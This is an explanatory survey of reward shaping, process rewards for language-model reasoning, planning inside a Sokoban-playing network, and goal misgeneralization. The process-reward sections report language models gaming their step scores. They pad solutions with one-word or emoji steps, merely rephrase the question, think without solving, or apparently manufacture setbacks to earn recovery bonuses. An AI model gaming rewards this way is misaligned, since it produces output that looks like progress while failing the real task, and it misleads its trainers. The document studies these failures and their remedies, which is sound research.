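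To prove this, add up the bonuses along any path through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, discounting each one by when it arrives:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + ...

The term γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s1) in the second, γ²Φ(s2) cancels −γ²Φ(s2), and so on. A sum that collapses like this is called telescoping. After T steps, all that remains is

γ^T × Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

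If the path ends in a state with zero potential, the first part is zero. If the path never ends, discounting shrinks the first part towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. They shift every policy's score by the same amount, so they can't change which policy scores highest.

The agent no longer gains by circling, because it loses the bonus on the way back. If Klassen's four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and we leave out discounting, as he does, a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives rewards of 2 and −4, a net loss of 2, the same as with no bonuses.

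The ideal potential is the value function itself. In the corridor, setting Φ(A) = 0.81, Φ(B) = 0.9, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0 gives these rewards:

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| C to B | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake earns an immediate negative reward, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew the exact value function wouldn't need to train the agent. In practice Φ is an estimate, much like the heuristics planners use.

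*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only if the bonus uses the same discount factor as the task and the potential is zero when the task ends. Suppose the corridor had a dead end beside C that also ended the task, and the designer gave it a potential of 2. Entering it from C would earn 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, while reaching the goal would earn a total of 0, so the agent would learn to prefer the dead end. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the agent is learning.

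Preserving the best policy isn't always desirable either, because a limited agent can do better with a reward that differs from the true objective, as the simulated bird did with its bonus for novelty.

### Better and worse first guesses

A bonus of this form has the same effect as starting the agent with better or worse estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learners. One receives the bonus, and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. He proves that if both have the same experiences, they adjust their estimates by the same amount at every step.

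The corridor shows why. Suppose both learners step back from B to A, and the first learner's estimates are all 0. The first learner's error is then just its bonus, 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The second learner receives no bonus, but it expected 0.9 at B and expects at most 0.81 at A, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The second learner's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Wiewiora shows that the two learners choose each action with the same probability under nearly all the usual selection methods, including those that sometimes explore at random. The result also covers Sarsa, the family of methods that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

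This explains both the theorem's guarantee and its limit, because a first guess doesn't change which policy is best but can greatly change how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. High estimates help because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to things it hasn't tried.

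High expectations in the wrong place slow learning, though. Suppose a designer gives a useless corner a potential of 10 when its true value is about 1, and the agent can wait there. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each wait lowers the estimate for waiting by only 1 percent. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will wait there about 230 times before it leaves. The theorem still holds because the agent does eventually leave, but the designers of a real robot might run out of time or money before then.

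Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on grids where the agent started in one corner and the goal was in the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of -1, and a move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used either this estimate or half of it as the potential. With either potential, the agent learned faster than it did with no bonus, so even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two helped.

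Another of their grids had subgoals. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If t is the estimated number of steps for the whole task and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −4 after the fourth. Reaching the goal raises it to 0. The agent therefore earns 8 for each flag and 4 for the goal, a total of 36 by any route. These are bonuses for subgoals, like those that misled the bicycle agent, but the agent can't earn any of them twice.

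Someone still has to supply Φ. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes earlier methods that derive it from a sequence of goals, user-written logical formulas, demonstrations, or a language model's knowledge of the task. A language model can also split the task into subtasks. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), simulated robots earned rewards for progress through such subtasks. They succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on some long tasks, such as lifting a peg upright, where the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

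### Paying language models for each step

A language model that solves a maths problem writes out a series of steps and then an answer. To train the model, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach but points out that every word of a long solution gets the same reward. The model doesn't learn which step determined the result. Researchers have therefore trained process reward models, separate networks that score each step.

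Early attempts to train on these scores had the same flaw as the bicycle reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model for correct answers and for the sum of its step scores. It ended up less accurate than when it was rewarded for correct answers alone. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", each scoring over 0.9, then steps of a single word or emoji, which still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The total reached 146.42. One remedy they propose is to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the sum telescopes and extra steps can't increase it without limit.

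Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that adding up step scores made training collapse almost from the start. Their scorer gave high marks to the opening steps, where the model thought about the problem, and low marks to mistakes in the solution. The model learned to think about problems without solving them. They instead scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.2, the sum is 1.6, and another step worth 0.9 raises it to 2.5 but leaves the minimum at −0.2. With this change, training on step scores did as well as training on correct answers, in 30 percent as many training steps. The best version of their strongest model also used answer checks for a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3 percent on five maths benchmarks. Other forms of cheating remained, such as answering in one step or none, and Cheng and colleagues had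 to deal with each separately.

### What counts as progress

A step can be correct without being useful, as when the model restates the question. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore define progress as the change a step makes in the probability of reaching the right answer. They estimate this probability before and after the step by having a language model, which they call the prover, finish the solution many times from each point.

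The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the prover is the model in training, the step rewards add nothing, because the standard training method already makes the same comparison. A very strong prover doesn't help much either, since it can recover from almost any step. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the original model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the model succeeds 30 percent of the time after a good step and 10 percent of the time after a bad one:

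| Prover | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Best of 4 distinguishes the steps most clearly. It also worked best in one of Setlur and colleagues' experiments, which compared several values of K when using progress scores to guide a search for solutions. When they trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. Rewarding progress gave over 7 percent higher accuracy than rewarding only the predicted correctness of the final answer, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data.

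They also tried rewarding each step for a strong prover's probability of success after it, rather than for how much the step changed that probability. The model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing earned a high reward without making progress.

Even a reward based on probabilities can leave a loophole if it compares the wrong moments. An earlier method called MRT paid each step by the final result minus the probability of success at that point. Suppose the model passes through two points and ends with the right answer, worth 1. If its chance is 0.5 at both, the bonuses are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If it makes a mess of the solution in between, so that its chance falls to 0.1 before it recovers, the bonuses are 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. With potential differences, the two solutions earn the same:

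Steady: (0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Detour: (0.1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.1) = 0.5

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a step lowered the chance of success. This rate showed late surges under MRT but fell steadily under their own method, which uses potential differences. They interpret the surges as the model deliberately creating problems to recover from. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, since unstable training can also make a model take more of these steps.

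Ai and colleagues define the potential as the share of short attempts to finish, each limited to about 16 tokens (words or parts of words), that give the right answer. They deliberately break the theorem's conditions by making the discount factor smaller for longer passages, which changes the best policy in favour of shorter solutions. A long passage that leaves the chance of success at 0.8 might earn 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, a penalty for making no progress. They prove that any correct solution still earns more than any incorrect one as long as the bonus has a weight below one half, and they used 0.3. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on each of three small models compared with rewarding only the answer, and solutions were 23 to 32 percent shorter. When they allowed the discount factor to fall to 0.7, the model began to stop reasoning before it had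 solved the problem.

Learned scores can also favour well-written mistakes. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to maximize a fraction with four variables. The model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of the correct value, about 0.81. Its reasoning was orderly, and the scorer gave it 0.736. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average score of the wrong attempts at the same problem, here 0.643, which leaves a bonus of only 0.093. With this and other changes, a small model solved 74.9 percent of the problems in a standard test, compared with 69.7 percent for a model trained only on correct answers.

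Checks that don't rely on a learned judge seem to do better. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a well-known set of step scores raised average performance on general reasoning by 1.2 points, and another set slightly lowered performance in maths. Rewards from running code and checking its intermediate results raised performance by 5.0 points on general reasoning and 3.8 in maths. Code and formal proofs make such checks possible, but most problems lack a reliable test of each step.

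Researchers who use the 1999 formula seldom have its guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model's use of a tool by whether the model could answer correctly afterwards, minus whether it could before. Its training method doesn't apply this bonus exactly as the theorem requires, so the paper treats the theorem only as a reason to expect the method to work. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), on training models to write computer-checked proofs, describes an ideal potential that rises until the first error and then drops sharply, which penalizes the step that caused the error. But nobody knows the true value function for proofs, so the paper uses this potential only as a model of good feedback.

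### What the division into states leaves out

So far, the reward function has represented the agent's ends and the value function the means. One philosophical objection is that this leaves out part of what an agent values, because its values also show in how it divides the world into states. Someone who gave up a strict diet years ago may have no wish to follow it and no guilt about breaking it. But if they still plan every meal by asking whether each dish is "allowed", the old concern still affects what they eat. On this view, they are ambivalent about the diet, and either their stated values or their categories could be what ought to change.

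One reply is that categories are tools for earning reward. A designer can choose the set of states that lets an agent earn the most reward for the least computation, and those states then reflect only the reward. This seems right for the bicycle but is less convincing for people, whose categories often have other sources. For example, French speakers watching videos are more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when someone changes direction. This matches how the two languages describe movement, and differences in what the viewers currently want don't explain it.

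The evidence shows that categories can have sources other than present values, but calling them values requires further argument. An outdated category might just be a bad habit, like taking the road to a former workplace. One test is how people react when they notice it. A dieter who is glad to stop asking "Is this allowed?" probably had only a habit, while one who is reluctant to stop may still care about the answer.

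How a problem is divided into states limits what a learner can achieve. In the grid with flags, Ng, Harada and Russell had to define the state to include which flags the agent had already collected. Otherwise the agent would have one set of estimates for each square, although the right direction depends on which flag comes next. No potential Φ could fix this, because it can reward only the progress that the states record.

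The division also limits which goals a reward function can express. For example, a robot alternates between two junctions, and its owner wants it always to turn the same way, whether left or right. Its reward depends only on the junction and the turn, so there are four possible rewards. "Always left" and "always right" together use each reward once, and so do the two policies that turn left at one junction and right at the other. The two good policies therefore have the same total score as the two bad ones, so they can't both beat both of the bad ones. Abel and Ho describe a general proof that every finite environment of this kind has some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no such reward function can express. If the state also records the robot's last turn, the owner can express the goal by rewarding the robot for repeating that turn.

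## A network that solves box-pushing puzzles: plans found inside a trained agent

The corridor agent's table of values ranks the possible next steps but contains nothing about the steps after them. A neural network trained on reward might be just a larger version of such a table, or it might have learned to plan. Behaviour alone can't show which, because good enough habits can look like planning. Several researchers have therefore looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game that is hard to solve without planning ahead.

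In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck and one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 0.01 for each step and 1 for pushing a box off a target, so it gained nothing by taking a box off a target and putting it back.

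The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps the numbers from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 percent of a set of levels not used in training. Nobody gave it a model of the game, a search procedure or a place to store subgoals.

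Guez and colleagues had already found a hint that such agents plan. The agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move. The delay would give an agent time to finish a plan, but it wouldn't obviously help one that relied on a fixed set of habits.

### Reading the plan with linear probes

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track, for every square, of the direction from which it will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each value can be up, down, left, right, or never, where "never" means the event won't happen again in that level. Both values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in correctly only after the agent had played the level to the end.

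They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading information from the numbers inside a network. A probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each of the network's numbers by the matching weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose the network stored only two numbers per square, and for one square they were 2 and 1. If the weights for "right" are 1 and 0, and the weights for "never" are −1 and 2, the totals are

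right: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2

never: −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0

so the probe answers "right". The real probes had 32 weights for each of the five answers. Bush and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,000 of the agent's games and tested them on 1,000 others.

A probe has to be simple, because a complicated one might compute the plan from the positions of the walls and boxes instead of reading it from the network. As a further check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the game's description of each square, which records only what is on it now.

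They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and raises few false alarms. They calculated it for each of the five answers and took the average. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because boxes never cross most squares. If the right answer is "never" for 93 squares in 100, a probe that always answers "never" is 93 percent accurate. But its F1 is about 0.96 for "never" and 0 for each direction, which averages only 0.19. These are the average scores:

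| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board description only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the next box push | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Direction from which the agent next enters | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The network also stores this information at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues also gave the probes the eight surrounding squares, the box score for the board description doubled to 0.52, while the score for layer 2 rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

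The network could have stored its plan in another form, such as an ordered list of moves. The researchers tested for this with larger probes, which took a whole layer as input and were trained to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes given the board alone. The network seems to store its plan as a map, with an arrow on each square that the agent or a box will cross.

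### How the plan forms

Reading the arrows after each pass through the network shows how the plan develops. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, a strategy some symbolic planners also use. The network can extend several routes in the same pass, whereas a standard planner extends one at a time.

The agent also changes planned routes that turn out not to work. In one level, the early plan took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have gotten behind it or reached another box and target. A few passes later, the plan switched to a longer route. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, even though one of them could reach only that target. The plan then sent the other box to a different target.

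The researchers also changed levels partway through. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but kept to the longer route in others. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements. The network also drew routes from boxes to targets in levels with no agent to push them.

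Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the process, mostly from levels they designed themselves, so the examples don't show how often each kind of revision happens. Averages over 1,000 games support the general picture. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, its arrows predicted what it went on to do with steadily increasing accuracy.

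Another experiment examined how the network uses the extra time. One box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earned an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. If routes grow backward from the far end, the network should need longer to detect the problem in longer corridors, and it did. The agent solved at least half the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two extra steps to reach that level for 10 squares and three for 14.

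### Writing in a different plan

A probe may read a plan accurately even if the network doesn't use that plan to choose its moves. The information about future moves could be a by-product of whatever does choose them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. To rule this out, researchers have to change the stored plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

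Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights to the network's numbers. In the two-number example, adding the weights for "never" changes the numbers from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3. The total for "right" is now 1 and the total for "never" is 5, so the probe's answer changes from "right" to "never". Whether the agent will also avoid the square is still an open question.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the network's internal representation, one layer at a time, to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.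 For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random weights often succeeded about 30 percent of the time, though the rate varied widely from one random set to another. Disturbing the squares on the short path can apparently be enough to make the agent take the long one, so a high success rate would mean little without this comparison. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random weights almost never worked. Leaving out the "never" marks made the interventions less successful, especially for the agent's own path, so much of the effect there came from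 closing the short path rather than marking the long one.

Sending an agent on a detour is also a fairly weak test, because many kinds of damage can make an agent perform worse. An intervention that makes it perform better is harder to explain away. Bush and colleagues therefore took 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked when it had no extra time. They wrote in an arrow for the agent at the corridor entrance, an arrow pushing the first box out of the way, or both. With the right layer and strength, the agent could then solve levels it otherwise failed, as if it had been given time to finish the plan itself. In layer 2, for example, the agent's arrow was highly effective, but the box's arrow did no better than random weights.

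The stored plan and the benefit of extra time also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps of standing still. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

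### A plan without much sign of search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a similar network, trained for 2 billion steps. They distinguish using a plan from searching for one. A network uses a plan if it represents its future actions and changing that representation changes what it does. It searches if it generates several full or partial plans, predicts how each would turn out, and selects the best.

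The researchers found strong evidence that the network uses a plan. They tested it on the hardest levels of a standard collection, where a greedy player fails. Their box probe had an F1 of 0.86 and predicted more than 90 percent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they changed a box's arrow, the box went the new way in 49.3 percent of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have left the box stuck, and the network did not follow it. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5 percent.

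Changing the agent's own arrows worked in only 7.1 percent of cases, or 20.7 percent by the more generous measure. Bush and colleagues achieved 90 percent or more, but in very different levels, where the agent could freely choose its path to the boxes. In an ordinary level, the boxes' routes largely determine where the agent has to walk. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from other purpose-built levels that the network relies on the agent's arrows mainly when the boxes' arrows give no guidance. The network also kept recomputing its plan. When the researchers imposed a poor route and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

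They called the evidence for search "very limited". They sometimes saw one plan replace another, but they couldn't find two plans stored at once or a value attached to each. The levels that needed more thinking time also didn't match those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. Failing to find search with probes is weak evidence that it isn't there, particularly since the network's method might look nothing like A*.

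The researchers also noticed that the agent often paced, walking in a loop back to where it began without touching a box. Pacing seems to have given it time to improve its plan, although each step carried a penalty of 0.1 in this version of the game. Most of the loops came in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor. In hard levels, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during a loop, compared with 1.37 at the same stage of other games. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, standing still replaced much of the pacing.

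The Sokoban agent loses reward with every loop it paces, but makes up the loss by later avoiding a push that would make the puzzle unsolvable. Its pacing is therefore an instrumental principle, unlike the circling of the bicycle agent, whose designers' rewards favored circling itself. The principle is apparently implicit, since a probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 0.31.

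### How the network draws a route

A year later, much of the same team examined this network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They looked separately at each of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for every square. Across the board, each number forms a map, which they call a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. They found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

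The team classed 59 of the channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. To check that the larger drop wasn't just because there were more plan channels, the team erased the stored information in a random 37 of the 59, which still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

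The network builds a route in several stages, though they overlap in practice:

1. Small filters detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start a short piece of route beside each.
2. Other filters copy each piece one square further, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
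4. Where two routes for a box leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In one level, a route growing back from a target reached a dead end. The negative number at the wall spread back to the last junction, and the network tried another direction and found the solution. When the researchers forced the numbers near the wall to be positive, the network never backed up and drew its route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at places where a route had suddenly weakened beside a negative number. This prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 percent of cases in the channels for the next ten or so moves. The network needs both kinds of channel because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions at different times.

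This account weakens the earlier doubt about search, because the network can hold two complete routes for one box at once and choose between them. The 2024 study had found no sign of this. Shorter routes usually win because all routes grow at about the same speed and a short one connects first. Training penalized every step, so shorter routes were better, but the network doesn't choose by comparing how much reward each route would earn, and the strength of a route in the channels doesn't reflect its length.

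Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving the network two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. Taking the route that connects first is thus a proxy for taking the shortest route, and the two rarely differ in ordinary play, where every route starts from nothing. By the team's own earlier definition, the network generates competing plans and rejects those that hit obstacles, but it only crudely estimates which of the rest is best. Whether that counts as search depends partly on how much evaluation one requires.

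The mechanism also explains some failures. In the 2024 study, the network solved easy but long zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, however long it ran. The later study found that its planned routes fade as they get longer, because the network had trained only on small boards and its filters were just strong enough for those. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 without retraining. The account predicted that this repair would work, which is good evidence that the account is right.

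The team found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. But they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels and can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent's starting position by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Changing the channels for the agent's own moves redirected it in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the earlier probe. For boxes, the difference was small, 86.3 against 82.5 percent. The 2025 paper attributes this to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan as well as to those that carried it. A probe learns whatever helps it predict, so even a successful intervention with a probe doesn't show exactly which numbers the network uses.

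### Is a planned box route a subgoal?

A box's next position is a subgoal only if the agent pursues it because it helps to solve the level. Predicting that the box will move right from a certain square isn't enough, since one can predict an outcome without aiming for it, as a commuter does when she predicts that her train will be late.

Much of the evidence supports this stronger description. Changing the route changes what the agent does. The network builds the route partly by working back from the target, and usually abandons it when a wall blocks the way. The agent's own path depends on the box's route. Some of the channels for the agent's movements copy this route but shift it by one square, to where the agent must stand to push the box. The agent gets behind the box in order to push it, and pushes it in order to fill the target, much as the General Problem Solver would have arranged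 these subgoals.

Unlike the General Problem Solver, the Sokoban network doesn't clearly keep its subgoals as separate items in a definite order. The nearest equivalent would be an entry such as "put this box on that target next". In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such an entry with one probe for the next box and another for the next target. The probes had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.54, but changing what they read altered the agent's behaviour in only about 5 percent of cases, and in 15 percent or less by a more generous measure. The network may store the order in some other form, or the order may emerge from whichever route is strongest at the time.

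The positions along a box's route can therefore reasonably count as subgoals, but there is little evidence that the network has a list of them or checks them against a stored purpose. It can also fail to coordinate them. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues present under the heading "Sussman's anomaly", after the block-stacking problem, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target.

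## Agents that collect keys: when a subgoal outlasts its use

The only way to solve a Sokoban level is to get the boxes onto the targets, so experimenters can't use the game to test whether the agent would stop pushing boxes if pushing them became useless. They can run a similar test in mazes with keys, because a key is useful only while there is something left to unlock. They can add spare keys or take away the locks and see whether the agent still goes after the keys.

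### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network on a maze game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

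The agent still navigated unfamiliar mazes, but it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in the training mazes.

The reward function wasn't at fault. The bicycle agent rode in circles because circling earned a reward, but this agent earned nothing for spare keys. The trouble was that the training mazes never had any. Each chest takes one key, so the number of chests the agent can open is

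chests it can open = the smaller of (number of keys, number of chests)

With 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open 3 chests, and a fourth key would let it open another. With 6 keys and 3 chests, it can still open only 3, so half the keys are useless. Opening a chest uses up one key and one chest, so in a training maze that starts with 3 keys and 6 chests, chests outnumber keys throughout. During training, an agent can therefore judge its prospects correctly either by counting keys or by comparing keys with chests. Agents using either method open the same chests and earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour comparing over counting.

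Langosco and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned the cruder rule because a proxy is often simpler than the real objective or gives more frequent feedback. Here the agent picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and it always picks up a key before opening a chest. The researchers compare such proxies to the human taste for rich food.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that loses its skills gets stuck or wanders instead. To tell the two apart, researchers compare whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a simple grid. A path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking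 agent. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and wandered when it started somewhere else.

### How many spare keys training needs

Adding a few mazes with spare keys to the training set may not be enough to stop an agent from hoarding keys. Suppose 1 percent of the training mazes have spare keys, and the agent gets half the possible reward in those because it hoards. Its average reward over all the mazes is then only half a percent below the maximum, and training may never correct such a small shortfall.

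Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards from 0 to 1 and assume that training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within a small ε of the best possible. If the levels where pursuing the proxy differs from pursuing the real goal make up at most a fraction ε of training, then training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy on every level.

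They also measured what share of the training mazes must have spare keys to prevent hoarding in practice. Most of their mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Standard training kept producing agents that hoarded keys until about 10 percent of the mazes had spare keys. The share varies with the task. In a simpler maze, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish the cheese usually lay on, it was enough for 1 percent of the mazes to separate the two.

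Agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game, also need only a little variety to learn to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to run to the end and mostly ignore a coin anywhere else. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

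To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent actually gets. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with spare keys, so it trains on these mazes more often until it learns to ignore the spares. When an algorithm calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 originally had spare keys.

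The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the highest reward the agent has earned in that maze. With this estimate, the same flexible version did worse than standard training on keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom opens many of them by chance, so its highest reward is low. The method then underestimates the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in the mazes where that gap is large.

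### Cutting the link between means and end

We can test whether an agent pursues something only as a means by arranging things so that it no longer helps achieve the end, then seeing whether the agent stops pursuing it. Adding spare keys is one way to do this. The cook in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* cares about cocoa only as far as it helps with the cake, and so would stop looking for cocoa once the cake was in the oven.

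In a version of this test called reward devaluation, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets less appealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill afterwards. Finally they give the rat the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. A rat that was pressing to get the pellets should now press less than a rat whose pellets kept their appeal, while one that was pressing out of habit should press about as much. If the lever still delivered pellets, the habitual rat could also learn from each unpleasant one to press less, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two. Rats typically press less if they have had only a little training, but after long training they often carry on.

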